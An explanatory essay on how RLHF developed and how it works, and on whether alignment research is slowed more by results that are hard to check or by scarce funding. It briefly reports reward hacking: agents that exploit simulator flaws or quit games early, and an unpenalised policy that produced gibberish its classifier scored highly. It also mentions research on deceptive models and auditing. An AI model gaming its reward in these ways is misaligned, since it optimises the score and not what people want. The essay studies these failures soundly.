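# How learning from human preferences went from a safety-team project to an industry standard, and what its history says about funding and verifiability

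## How a model is trained from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. A few safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to deep learning in 2017, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI had used it to help train ChatGPT. RLHF began as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, so its history bears on a wider dispute about why such research moves quickly or slowly. Was RLHF already advancing fast before commercial money reached it? If so, does the ease of checking its results explain that speed better than funding does?

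### Rewards that nobody can write down

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. Over many rounds it learns to heat a cold room and keep the heater off in a warm one, because those actions earned more reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, but the principle is the same.

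The thermostat is an easy case because its designer can write the reward in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, a robot that cleans a table and a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function would correspond to a clean table. A rough approximation is risky because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, whether or not the designer wants it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists examples of this, including agents that exploited flaws in a simulator and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

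People do recognise a clean table when they see one. They could also demonstrate the task for the machine to imitate, but people can judge many things that they cannot demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which a person would struggle to steer by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues point out another limit of imitation, which is that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator.

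Deep reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch and score every action. RLHF therefore trains an additional network, the reward model, on a modest number of human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an output. The reward model then does most of the scoring.

The difficulty is greater still with language, because a good answer to a question has no clear definition. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the optimisation methods came from control engineering, where success is clearly defined, for example as using the least energy to complete a manoeuvre.

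### From comparisons to a score

Training begins with the policy producing outputs. In the 2017 experiments, these were one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game. With a language model, they are several responses to the same prompt. A labeler, a person paid to judge the outputs, says which is better, and each such judgement is called a comparison. Christiano and colleagues showed labelers two clips at a time and also let them call a tie or decline to choose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers four pieces of text at once and asked for the best, so that they did not have to reread the prompt for every pair.

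Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to score outputs out of ten, before turning to comparisons. Two careful labelers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing output. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with simple strategies. A comparison gives less information than a well-considered score, but it does not depend on how a person uses a scale.

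The next step turns comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores. For a video clip, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip; for text, it is usually a single number for the whole response. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

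Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The penalty for error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. The loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, if the labeler chose A, and −log(0.27), or about 1.31, if the labeler chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

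Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers usually shift the scores so that they average zero. People would probably prefer an output that scores 2 to one that scores 1, but both outputs could be bad.

Labelers also make mistakes, and the plain formula gives these too much weight. If the gap between two outputs is 10 and the labeler accidentally picks the wrong one, the loss is about 10, enough to outweigh dozens of ordinary judgements. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which reduces the loss from the same mistake to about 3.

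### Training against the score

Given a reward model, the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. No person takes part in this step, which saves human labour. In the text experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy produced two million outputs in a run, while the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human judgements.

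The steps then repeat. As the policy changes, its outputs look less like the ones the labelers judged, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Researchers therefore collect comparisons on fresh outputs and fit the reward model again. Christiano and colleagues ran sampling, labeling and training side by side, each feeding the next. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting comparisons continuously and found the process hard to debug, since a bug in any part broke the whole process. They recommended collecting them in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

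Between one refit and the next, though, the policy can still drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates. For language models the standard protection is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model with which training started. Ziegler and colleagues write the resulting reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to that response, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting. The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is what the logarithm averages out to over the policy's own responses.

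If a response has a score of 2, β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the reward is 1.5. A log-ratio of 5 means that the policy is about 148 times as likely to write this response as the starting model was. A plainer response that scores 1.6, and that both models are equally likely to write, has no penalty, so its reward is higher, at 1.6.

Ziegler and colleagues also give the best possible policy under this formula, which writes each response with probability proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). This is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by score. If β is 1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 2.7. If β is 0.1, the value that the researchers used for news summaries, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty therefore allows large changes, but a response that the starting model would never write stays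 at zero probability however well it scores.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy without the penalty. Its task was to continue passages from books, and its reward came from an automatic classifier that rated how positive the text was. In the published samples, the policy followed every passage with the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this sort of output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for variety made the output slightly more varied, but it was still gibberish. The classifier had been trained on Amazon reviews, so its scores meant little on text that no reviewer would write. A reward model fitted to human comparisons has the same weakness, because it was also trained on a limited sample of outputs. The failure is an extreme case of reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after it has stopped tracking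 what people want.

The penalty can also help define the task. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labelers to judge style and relied largely on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty as of 2026.

### Where RLHF comes in the making of a language model

The starting model has already been trained. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Lambert illustrates the effect with an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was", which he gave to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office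 and stopped.

Developers usually make the first part of that change by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of the base model on example answers that people have written or chosen. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but it now trains on questions followed by good answers, which teaches it to respond to a question instead of continuing the text. Supervised fine-tuning provides no information about worse answers, because the model sees one response to copy and no others to compare it with. RLHF supplies that information, for whole responses instead of word by word. After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually collect comparisons, build a reward model, often from the same fine-tuned model with its output changed to a single number, and then apply reinforcement learning.

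Post-training is everything done to a model after the base model is built. RLHF was central to it in 2022. By 2026 post-training also included much reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer without human judgement, such as mathematics problems. Lambert argues that, at least where post-training is light, the base model determines most of what the final model can do, and post-training brings out those abilities. If he is right, an improvement in a model trained with RLHF is not by itself evidence that RLHF has improved, because the base model may have been better.

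### Learning from human judgements before 2017

The idea is much older than its use in deep learning. In TAMER, a system from 2009, an agent learned from scores that people gave its actions as it worked. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. The name RLHF came later. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues credited much of their own method to this earlier work and described its limits. By their account, TAMER dealt with much simpler settings, in which a program could learn the desired policy fairly quickly. Later systems by Akrour and colleagues used the same basic approach as the 2017 work, but only on small problems. Their continuous tasks had at most four degrees of freedom, and they assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of hand-coded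 features. Wilson and colleagues worked out in 2012 how to ask for comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, but they tested the method on answers generated by their own statistical model instead of by people. Christiano and colleagues had a reason to stress these limits, since they were setting their own contribution apart, but they claim only to have scaled the approach up to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games with no hand-coded features.

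## Two explanations for slow alignment research: hard to check, or poorly funded

Many people in AI safety think that alignment research lags behind capabilities research, the work of making AI systems able to do more. This is largely an impression, because the two have no common unit of progress. In *AI capabilities research seems to be outpacing AI alignment research*, Matuschak (2023) presents it as an impression he formed over about 15 years of watching both fields. He also reports Matthew Barnett's objection that if alignment were falling behind, each new model should be more misaligned than the last, and that this has not happened. Matuschak suspects that alignment has kept up mostly because companies recently began trying harder to align their models.

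People who accept that alignment research lags tend to explain it in one of two ways. Some say its results are hard to check, so researchers struggle to tell which ideas work. Others say the field has had too few people and too little money. Better tests would help in the first case, and bigger budgets in the second. RLHF is a useful case because researchers may have been able to check its results quickly before it had commercial money, meaning money invested or earned in pursuit of profit.

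### The case that alignment research is hard to check

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" domains, they check whether a clear quantity has improved, such as a language model's loss when predicting text. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because mathematicians have strong methods for checking proofs. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, experiments and proofs settle little, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing. He considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker in these fields.

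Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check its results, regardless of how the author arrived at them. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't class it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

Capabilities researchers have many metrics to improve, and they also do a good deal of normal science. Alignment research is more mixed. Much of it is experimental, and Carlsmith expects people to evaluate that part about as well as they evaluate other sciences. Some of it also has a metric, such as how often a model flatters its users. But alignment researchers also try to identify dangers they cannot yet test for, and to combine scattered evidence into an overall judgement that a system is safe. Carlsmith worries most about this kind of work.

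*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot write down the rule they use. Others are "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. The paper's example is the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity.

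Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure it against a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a powerful model would cause serious harm once deployed, and they cannot safely deploy it to find out. Instead they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal about the powerful model. The results are also hard to combine, because ten papers that together look like strong evidence that a model is safe can all be wrong if they rest on the same false assumption.

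In a related note for the institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while a petri dish test is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient. A company that wants an AI system to make money can move gradually from a virtual trading account to a real one, and then to the value of a whole firm. Each step brings more direct feedback and more risk, but even an irresponsible company could survive several attempts. Griffin doubts that any such path exists for aligning a system much more capable than people.

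All three works are about whether AI systems could take over alignment research, not why human researchers have been slow. But the obstacle applies to people too, and Bowkis and colleagues say that human research contains the same kind of undetected error. Their main worry is false confidence, but the lack of clear answers could plausibly slow research as well. Researchers may spend years on a bad idea that a clear answer would have let them drop, and their colleagues may never agree on which results to build on.

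Some people dispute that feedback is so scarce. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. He argues that no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because progress is smooth and new models need a lot of capital. If he is right, alignment researchers have the direct feedback that Griffin thinks they lack. Carlsmith sees a commercial reason for hope, since companies that want AI systems to devise business strategies or cancer treatments must also learn to evaluate fuzzy work, and their methods might carry over to alignment.

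There is also some evidence that alignment work speeds up when its results can be measured numerically. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described AI agents that searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, which it measured with benchmarks. For deception, the best method the agents found beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But Anthropic is heavily funded, so this cannot show what quick checks would achieve without money.

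*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes a similar approach to auditing, the practice of investigating an AI system for worrying behaviour or goals. Its model is a set of experiments in which researchers measured how often auditing agents succeeded in an auditing game, then varied the tools to see which helped. A commenter on the proposal objected that great science comes from new concepts that nobody can score against the old ones, and that chasing numbers would steer alignment researchers away from what they ought to contribute. If the commenter is right, adding a metric may speed up research only because researchers switch to different work.

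### The case that it lacks people and money

Aschenbrenner (2023) gives the plainest defence of the funding explanation in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He estimated that there were about 300 technical alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, a guess based on the 30,000 who attended one conference. At OpenAI, which had around 400 employees, he counted about seven people on the team working on how to align systems more capable than humans. He concluded that slow progress so far is almost no evidence that alignment is intractable, because so small an effort would not have built GPT-4 either. He compared the situation to covid vaccine development, arguing that alignment research was getting the equivalent of a few laboratory grants when it needed something like Operation Warp Speed, the American government's crash programme.

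The complaint about funding is partly about a shortage of researchers, which money does not always fix. Aschenbrenner himself said that OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but could find few great ones working on the problem. More money might help train them, but that would take years. He also thought alignment was becoming a "real science" because researchers could now run experiments on actual models, which is close to the view that progress depends on being able to check the work. Few people hold only one of the two explanations. Carlsmith, for example, lists too little computing power, staff and money as one way for alignment research to fail, and the difficulty of checking it as another.

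Calls to give safety research a larger share of resources are common. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The starting scenario in Gan's economic model assumes that a company gives 5% of its computing power to safety research and 50% to capabilities research. These figures are not measurements of what companies do.

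*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, shows a looser connection between funding and research than one would expect if money were the main constraint. Papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset records only about $1 million in grants for the subject. But the dataset leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers, which could be far more, and paper counts measure attention better than progress.

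According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview, a philanthropic adviser, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. If alignment research is slow mainly because it lacks money, increases like this should eventually speed up even the work that is hard to check.

Neither side seems to have examined the history of RLHF with this question in mind. Aschenbrenner mentions RLHF mainly to say that it works well on current models and will probably fail on systems whose outputs people cannot judge. The argument from RLHF against the funding explanation is therefore pieced together from claims that people make separately.

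### Two things that "verifiable" can mean

Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably people can tell whether a research result is a real advance. With RLHF, it can refer to two very different checks.

A preference check tests whether people prefer a new system's outputs to another system's. The new system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose labelers make 400 independent comparisons, which is a modest amount of work, and choose the new system 60% of the time. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the researchers can be confident that labelers prefer the new system.

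Checking alignment means finding out whether a training method has made a model do what people want, including in untested situations and on tasks that people cannot judge. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a future model that helps run a business and proposes a plan with so many actions and so much code that no human can tell whether it breaks the law. Labelers might well prefer this plan to a simpler one, but the win rate would not show whether it was legal. More comparisons would narrow the margin of error around the win rate, but they would not correct a mistake that all the labelers share.

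For some tasks, checking whether people prefer an output is close to checking whether it is good. Bowkis and colleagues treat writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can give a reliable signal about its quality. On hard-to-supervise tasks, they argue, human approval does not show that an answer is correct. The claim that RLHF was quick to verify is therefore much safer if it means that researchers could quickly check whether people preferred the outputs.

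### The argument from RLHF

The argument has four premises:

1. RLHF was alignment research.
2. Researchers could check its results quickly.
3. It advanced fast before commercial money reached it.
4. Nothing else explains its speed.

Therefore, quick checks can produce fast progress in alignment research without commercial money.

The first premise depends on the definition of alignment research. If the definition is based on aims, the 2017 work qualifies, because the researchers wanted to train machines on goals that nobody could write down. A critic could reply that outputs people prefer also make a better product, so RLHF was capabilities research all along. Gan notes that alignment and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, and that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities.

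Griffin suggests another way to distinguish alignment research from other work, as the difference between getting what you want and getting what you can measure. Applied strictly, this would make alignment research hard to check by definition, because work would stop counting as alignment research as soon as someone could measure its success. No example could then count against the claim that alignment research is hard to check. The argument from RLHF only makes sense if the researchers' aim determines whether their work is alignment research.

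Premise 2 is easiest to defend for preference checks, and the conclusion can't be broader than the premise. If researchers could quickly verify only that people liked the outputs, RLHF is evidence only about how fast research moves when it aims for human approval.

Premise 3 needs a standard for "fast", because RLHF could have been fast compared with other alignment research of the same years and still slow compared with capabilities research. A project can also be well funded without commercial money. OpenAI, for example, received a $30 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy in March 2017. If grants like this paid for the speed, defenders of the funding explanation could say that alignment research needs money and that the source matters little.

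Premise 4 relies on elimination, so its strength depends on which alternative explanations have been ruled out. Better base models, unusually able researchers or an unusually easy problem could each have made RLHF progress quickly. Several of these could also have contributed alongside quick checks, which would then explain only part of the speed.

Even if all four premises hold, they support only a modest conclusion about what quick checks can do, which one case is enough to show. They don't show that money is useless, since labelers and computing power cost money and RLHF might have advanced even faster with a larger budget. They also don't show that slow checks explain why other alignment research lags, since that research may also be short of people. Aschenbrenner could accept every premise and still ask for billions of dollars, because the problem he wants to solve begins where labelers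 can no longer judge the outputs.

### What each explanation predicts

If one takes each explanation in its pure form, they agree about half of the possible cases:

| | Results are quick to check | Results are slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Little money** | Checking explanation: fast progress. Funding explanation: slow progress. | Both: slow progress. |
| **Plenty of money** | Both: fast progress. | Checking explanation: slow progress. Funding explanation: fast progress. |

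Both explanations predict fast progress in commercial capabilities research, which is well funded and easy to check, and slow progress in much conceptual alignment research, which is neither. The contrast between the two fields started the dispute, but it can't show which explanation is right. RLHF is a more useful case because, before it attracted commercial money, it may have been easy to check but poorly funded. Fast progress in that period would count against the funding explanation, and also against a mixed view that research needs both money and quick checks.

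A good example of well-funded work that is hard to check (the lower right) would be just as useful, but it is difficult to find. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on supervising AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The team was promised resources but did not have years to use them, so its history reveals little about what a well-funded attempt would have achieved.

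### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Research that is well funded also tends to be quick to check, partly because revenue is itself a check on capabilities research. Griffin points out that a task with no clear standard, such as writing a good document about company culture, may still affect profit, which a company can measure. When customers pay for a model, the developer gets money and learns that the model is useful. If progress then speeds up, it is hard to tell whether the money or the feedback caused it.

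Research can also attract money because it is easy to check. Investors cannot easily judge a theory of how a future AI system might deceive its makers, but they can see a benchmark score rise or try a product themselves. This probably influences where they put their money. If so, work that was already moving quickly because it was easy to check would attract funds, and a later observer would find a well-funded field making fast progress.

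Funding also pays for ways to check results. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists no itemised grants before 2024 for evaluations, the tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI systems. It lists about $96.7 million from 2024 onward, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. If those tests make other alignment research faster, the result would fit both explanations.

For these reasons, the growth of RLHF research after the method became commercially valuable is weak evidence for either side. The same dataset contains 25 papers on RLHF and related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. By then, RLHF's results could be checked quickly, rich companies were using it, and there was a large market for the models it helped to train.

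A better comparison would keep the people and money roughly constant and vary how easy the work was to check, and the 2017 researchers' later work comes close to this. In 2018 Christiano and Leike, listed first and second on the 2017 paper, each led a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for a person to judge unaided. Christiano's was iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into easier pieces, and Leike's was recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Carlsmith lists both as conceptual research, though he notes that hypotheses from such work became easier to test as models improved. In 2026 Bowkis and colleagues still found it unclear whether the proposals would work for hard-to-supervise research tasks. Because the researchers were the same and their resources were probably similar, the contrast with RLHF favours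 the checking explanation. But the 2018 proposals also addressed a harder problem, which might have taken longer even if it had been easy to check.

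## When commercial money arrived, and what kind

The third premise of the argument from RLHF is that the method advanced fast before commercial money reached it. To test this, we need to know when the money arrived, and there are several possible dates. Google was already paying some of the researchers in 2017. OpenAI, which did most of the later work, took its first large corporate investment in 2019 and opened a service for customers in 2020. Competitors rushed in only after ChatGPT.

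### Four kinds of commercial money

Commercial money can help a line of research in four ways. It can fund the project's own salaries, labelers and computing power for experiments. It can pay for the base models the researchers start from and the machines that train those models. Once there is a product, its users bring in revenue, and developers learn from their requests what people want from it. The prospect of profit can also draw in competitors, who hire their own teams.

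These affect progress differently. A larger budget lets a team try more ideas, while a better base model can improve the results by itself. Aschenbrenner's complaint about the shortage of researchers is mostly about the first kind of money. The four kinds also reached RLHF at different times:

| What the money provides | When it reached RLHF | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own budget | 2017, for part of the work | Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 |
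| Base models and computing | 2019 | OpenAI announced a for-profit company in March; Microsoft invested in July |
| Paying users and their data | From June 2020 | OpenAI opened its models to outside developers |
| Competitors seeking profit | From late 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November; Microsoft made a further investment in January 2023 |

### Who paid for the 2017 work

The first paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," had six authors. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Tom Brown listed no employer. The other three, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind and gave google.com email addresses, so half the group drew salaries from a subsidiary of a very profitable company. If any commercial money counts, the third premise is false from the start.

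A more reasonable way to frame the premise is to ask whether anyone was paying for RLHF in the hope of profiting from it. Google bought DeepMind three years before the paper, so it can't have bought the company for this result. But Google still paid for researchers' time, and a defender of the funding explanation could fairly say that these researchers were never short of support.

Donations funded OpenAI's share of the work. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, it announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion". In a motion filed in *Musk v. OpenAI*, OpenAI (2025) cites tax filings that show only about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, or roughly 13% of the pledge.

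In that lawsuit Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the verdict was about the deadline, it doesn't settle who promised what at the founding, and each side's claims about that need some caution. The sums are less doubtful, since OpenAI (2024) reported less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which fits the total in the tax filings. OPB puts Musk's contribution at $38 million.

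The donation most closely tied to safety was the Open Philanthropy grant of March 2017, which promised $10 million a year for three years. If OpenAI received the full $30 million, the grant made up more than a fifth of the donations in the tax filings. Open Philanthropy (2017) explains that OpenAI first asked for money for safety research. The foundation instead offered general support and a partnership in which its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research that he found promising.

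The grant was for general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, so it doesn't show how much the safety researchers received. They did have unusually good access to the donor. The foundation disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

The lawsuit also produced rare evidence on whether more money would have helped. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces private notes that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in November 2017, a few months after the RLHF paper. He estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Brockman was thinking of the whole organisation, so the safety researchers might still have wanted more. But he was writing for himself, with no obvious reason to play down OpenAI's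 needs, and his remark suggests that lack of money was not holding OpenAI back that year.

By 2018 OpenAI's finances had worsened. Musk had stopped his quarterly donations, which The Mendocino Voice puts at $5 million each. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the trial, chief executive Sam Altman testified that OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring". It had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. The main donors included Amazon Web Services, so even donations could come from a company that sold computing power.

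Altman had reason to stress the shortage, since it helped justify creating a for-profit company. Still, the amount raised was only a third of Brockman's upper estimate for the year. The shortage matters for RLHF because OpenAI also expanded its work on language models and human preferences in 2018, and the team grew while the organisation was struggling to raise money.

### The people who did the work

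*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) gives the fullest account of the team. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to thought it impractical to train AI systems on expensive human judgements, and he wanted to show that it could work. At first he considered using a program to simulate the feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

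Christiano planned to have a version for language models by mid-2018. His colleague Alec Radford had helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 using an LSTM, an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about the same time, also thought language was the most important area to study. He hoped to go beyond RLHF to debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models.

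That team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano says it had to build a lot of infrastructure because OpenAI was developing its language model GPT-2 at the same time, and that his original schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. He doesn't attribute any of the delay to money, but he was writing to defend the research, not to explain its pace.

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Under him, it published a follow-up paper on summaries in 2020, which improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members then began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Other members turned to tasks that people need AI systems' help with. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike, his co-author from DeepMind, took over the original team.

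Judging by the author lists, the group was probably small. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues had eight authors, all at OpenAI, and three of them (Brown, Amodei and Christiano) had also worked on the 2017 paper. Together the two papers have eleven authors. These counts are only a rough measure of effort. The list of eight probably overstates the number of full-time researchers, since Amodei had managerial duties and Radford also worked on GPT-2, but it omits the labelers, whom OpenAI hired through Scale AI, and any engineers who were not authors.

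In March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees, so the eight authors made up about 8% of the staff, even if they worked on nothing else. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year comes to $1.25 million per author. OpenAI may have divided the money differently, but a single grant could plausibly have covered the team's salaries and labelers at first, without commercial money.

### Investors and base models

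The cost of base models, by contrast, was rising much faster than donations. OpenAI (2025), in counterclaims against Musk, traces the problem to its work on Dota, a competitive video game. Its researchers found that more computing power kept improving play, and the founders concluded that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year. In 2017 they began discussing a for-profit company that could take investment.

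The date OpenAI became commercial depends on the document used. According to the counterclaims, its new company, OpenAI L.P., was legally formed on 19 September 2018, but OpenAI did not announce it until 11 March 2019. The company was "capped-profit": investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said that the company would need billions for computing and staff, but that for the time being it would concentrate on new technology and have no commercial products.

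The first investors in OpenAI included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* lists a Hoffman foundation, apparently the same one, among the donors of 2018. If so, the foundation went from donating to OpenAI to investing in it within about a year, and its money changed from charitable to commercial while paying for much the same things.

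In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, more than seven times what donors gave between 2016 and 2020, as part of a deal to supply it with computing power. According to Fortune (2019), this mattered because OpenAI, as a nonprofit, lacked an advantage of many corporate AI laboratories, which belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so did not have to pay market rates for server time.

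The 2019 paper on training language models from human preferences came out two months after the Microsoft deal, but most of the work must have been done earlier. Irving had started the team in 2018, and the paper's base model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post he first drafted the day after the capped-profit announcement, dates GPT-2 to a month before that announcement. Microsoft's money can therefore have helped only at the end, although the publication date alone would suggest that it paid for the whole project.

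The 2020 paper is harder to separate from investment. Its models were of the same type as GPT-3, though much smaller than the largest version. OpenAI says that GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, its 2018 model. Donations could probably have paid for some of the smaller models, but it is doubtful that they could have paid for the whole GPT-3 programme, since the nonprofit raised less than $50 million in 2018. So by 2020 the safety team was benefiting from investors' money through the models it used, even though it did not need that money for its own costs.

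### Customers, then competitors

OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020 and began offering its models to developers through an application programming interface (API), which let the developers' own programs send requests to the models. The service gave OpenAI customers and a supply of real requests, some of which the InstructGPT team later used in training. OpenAI had no such service in 2017 or 2019, so customers can't account for the results from those years. They probably had little effect on the 2020 paper either, since it came out about three months after the launch.

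The fourth kind of money took even longer to arrive. Investors' hopes of profiting from OpenAI, which dated from 2019, do not show that other companies thought RLHF was worth copying. In a comment on Christiano's post, a critic wrote that when ChatGPT was released, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff included many of the same people. He may have overlooked work at DeepMind, which had studied the method since 2017. If he was even roughly right, most of the industry went five years without adopting RLHF after a public demonstration that it worked.

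The critic mainly argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He estimated that ChatGPT alone did as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, and he gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano replied that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He argued that ChatGPT caused such a stir because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how far the models had come. He added that language-model start-ups were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations. If he is right, investment was coming to language models in general, and RLHF benefited because developers used it to make them.

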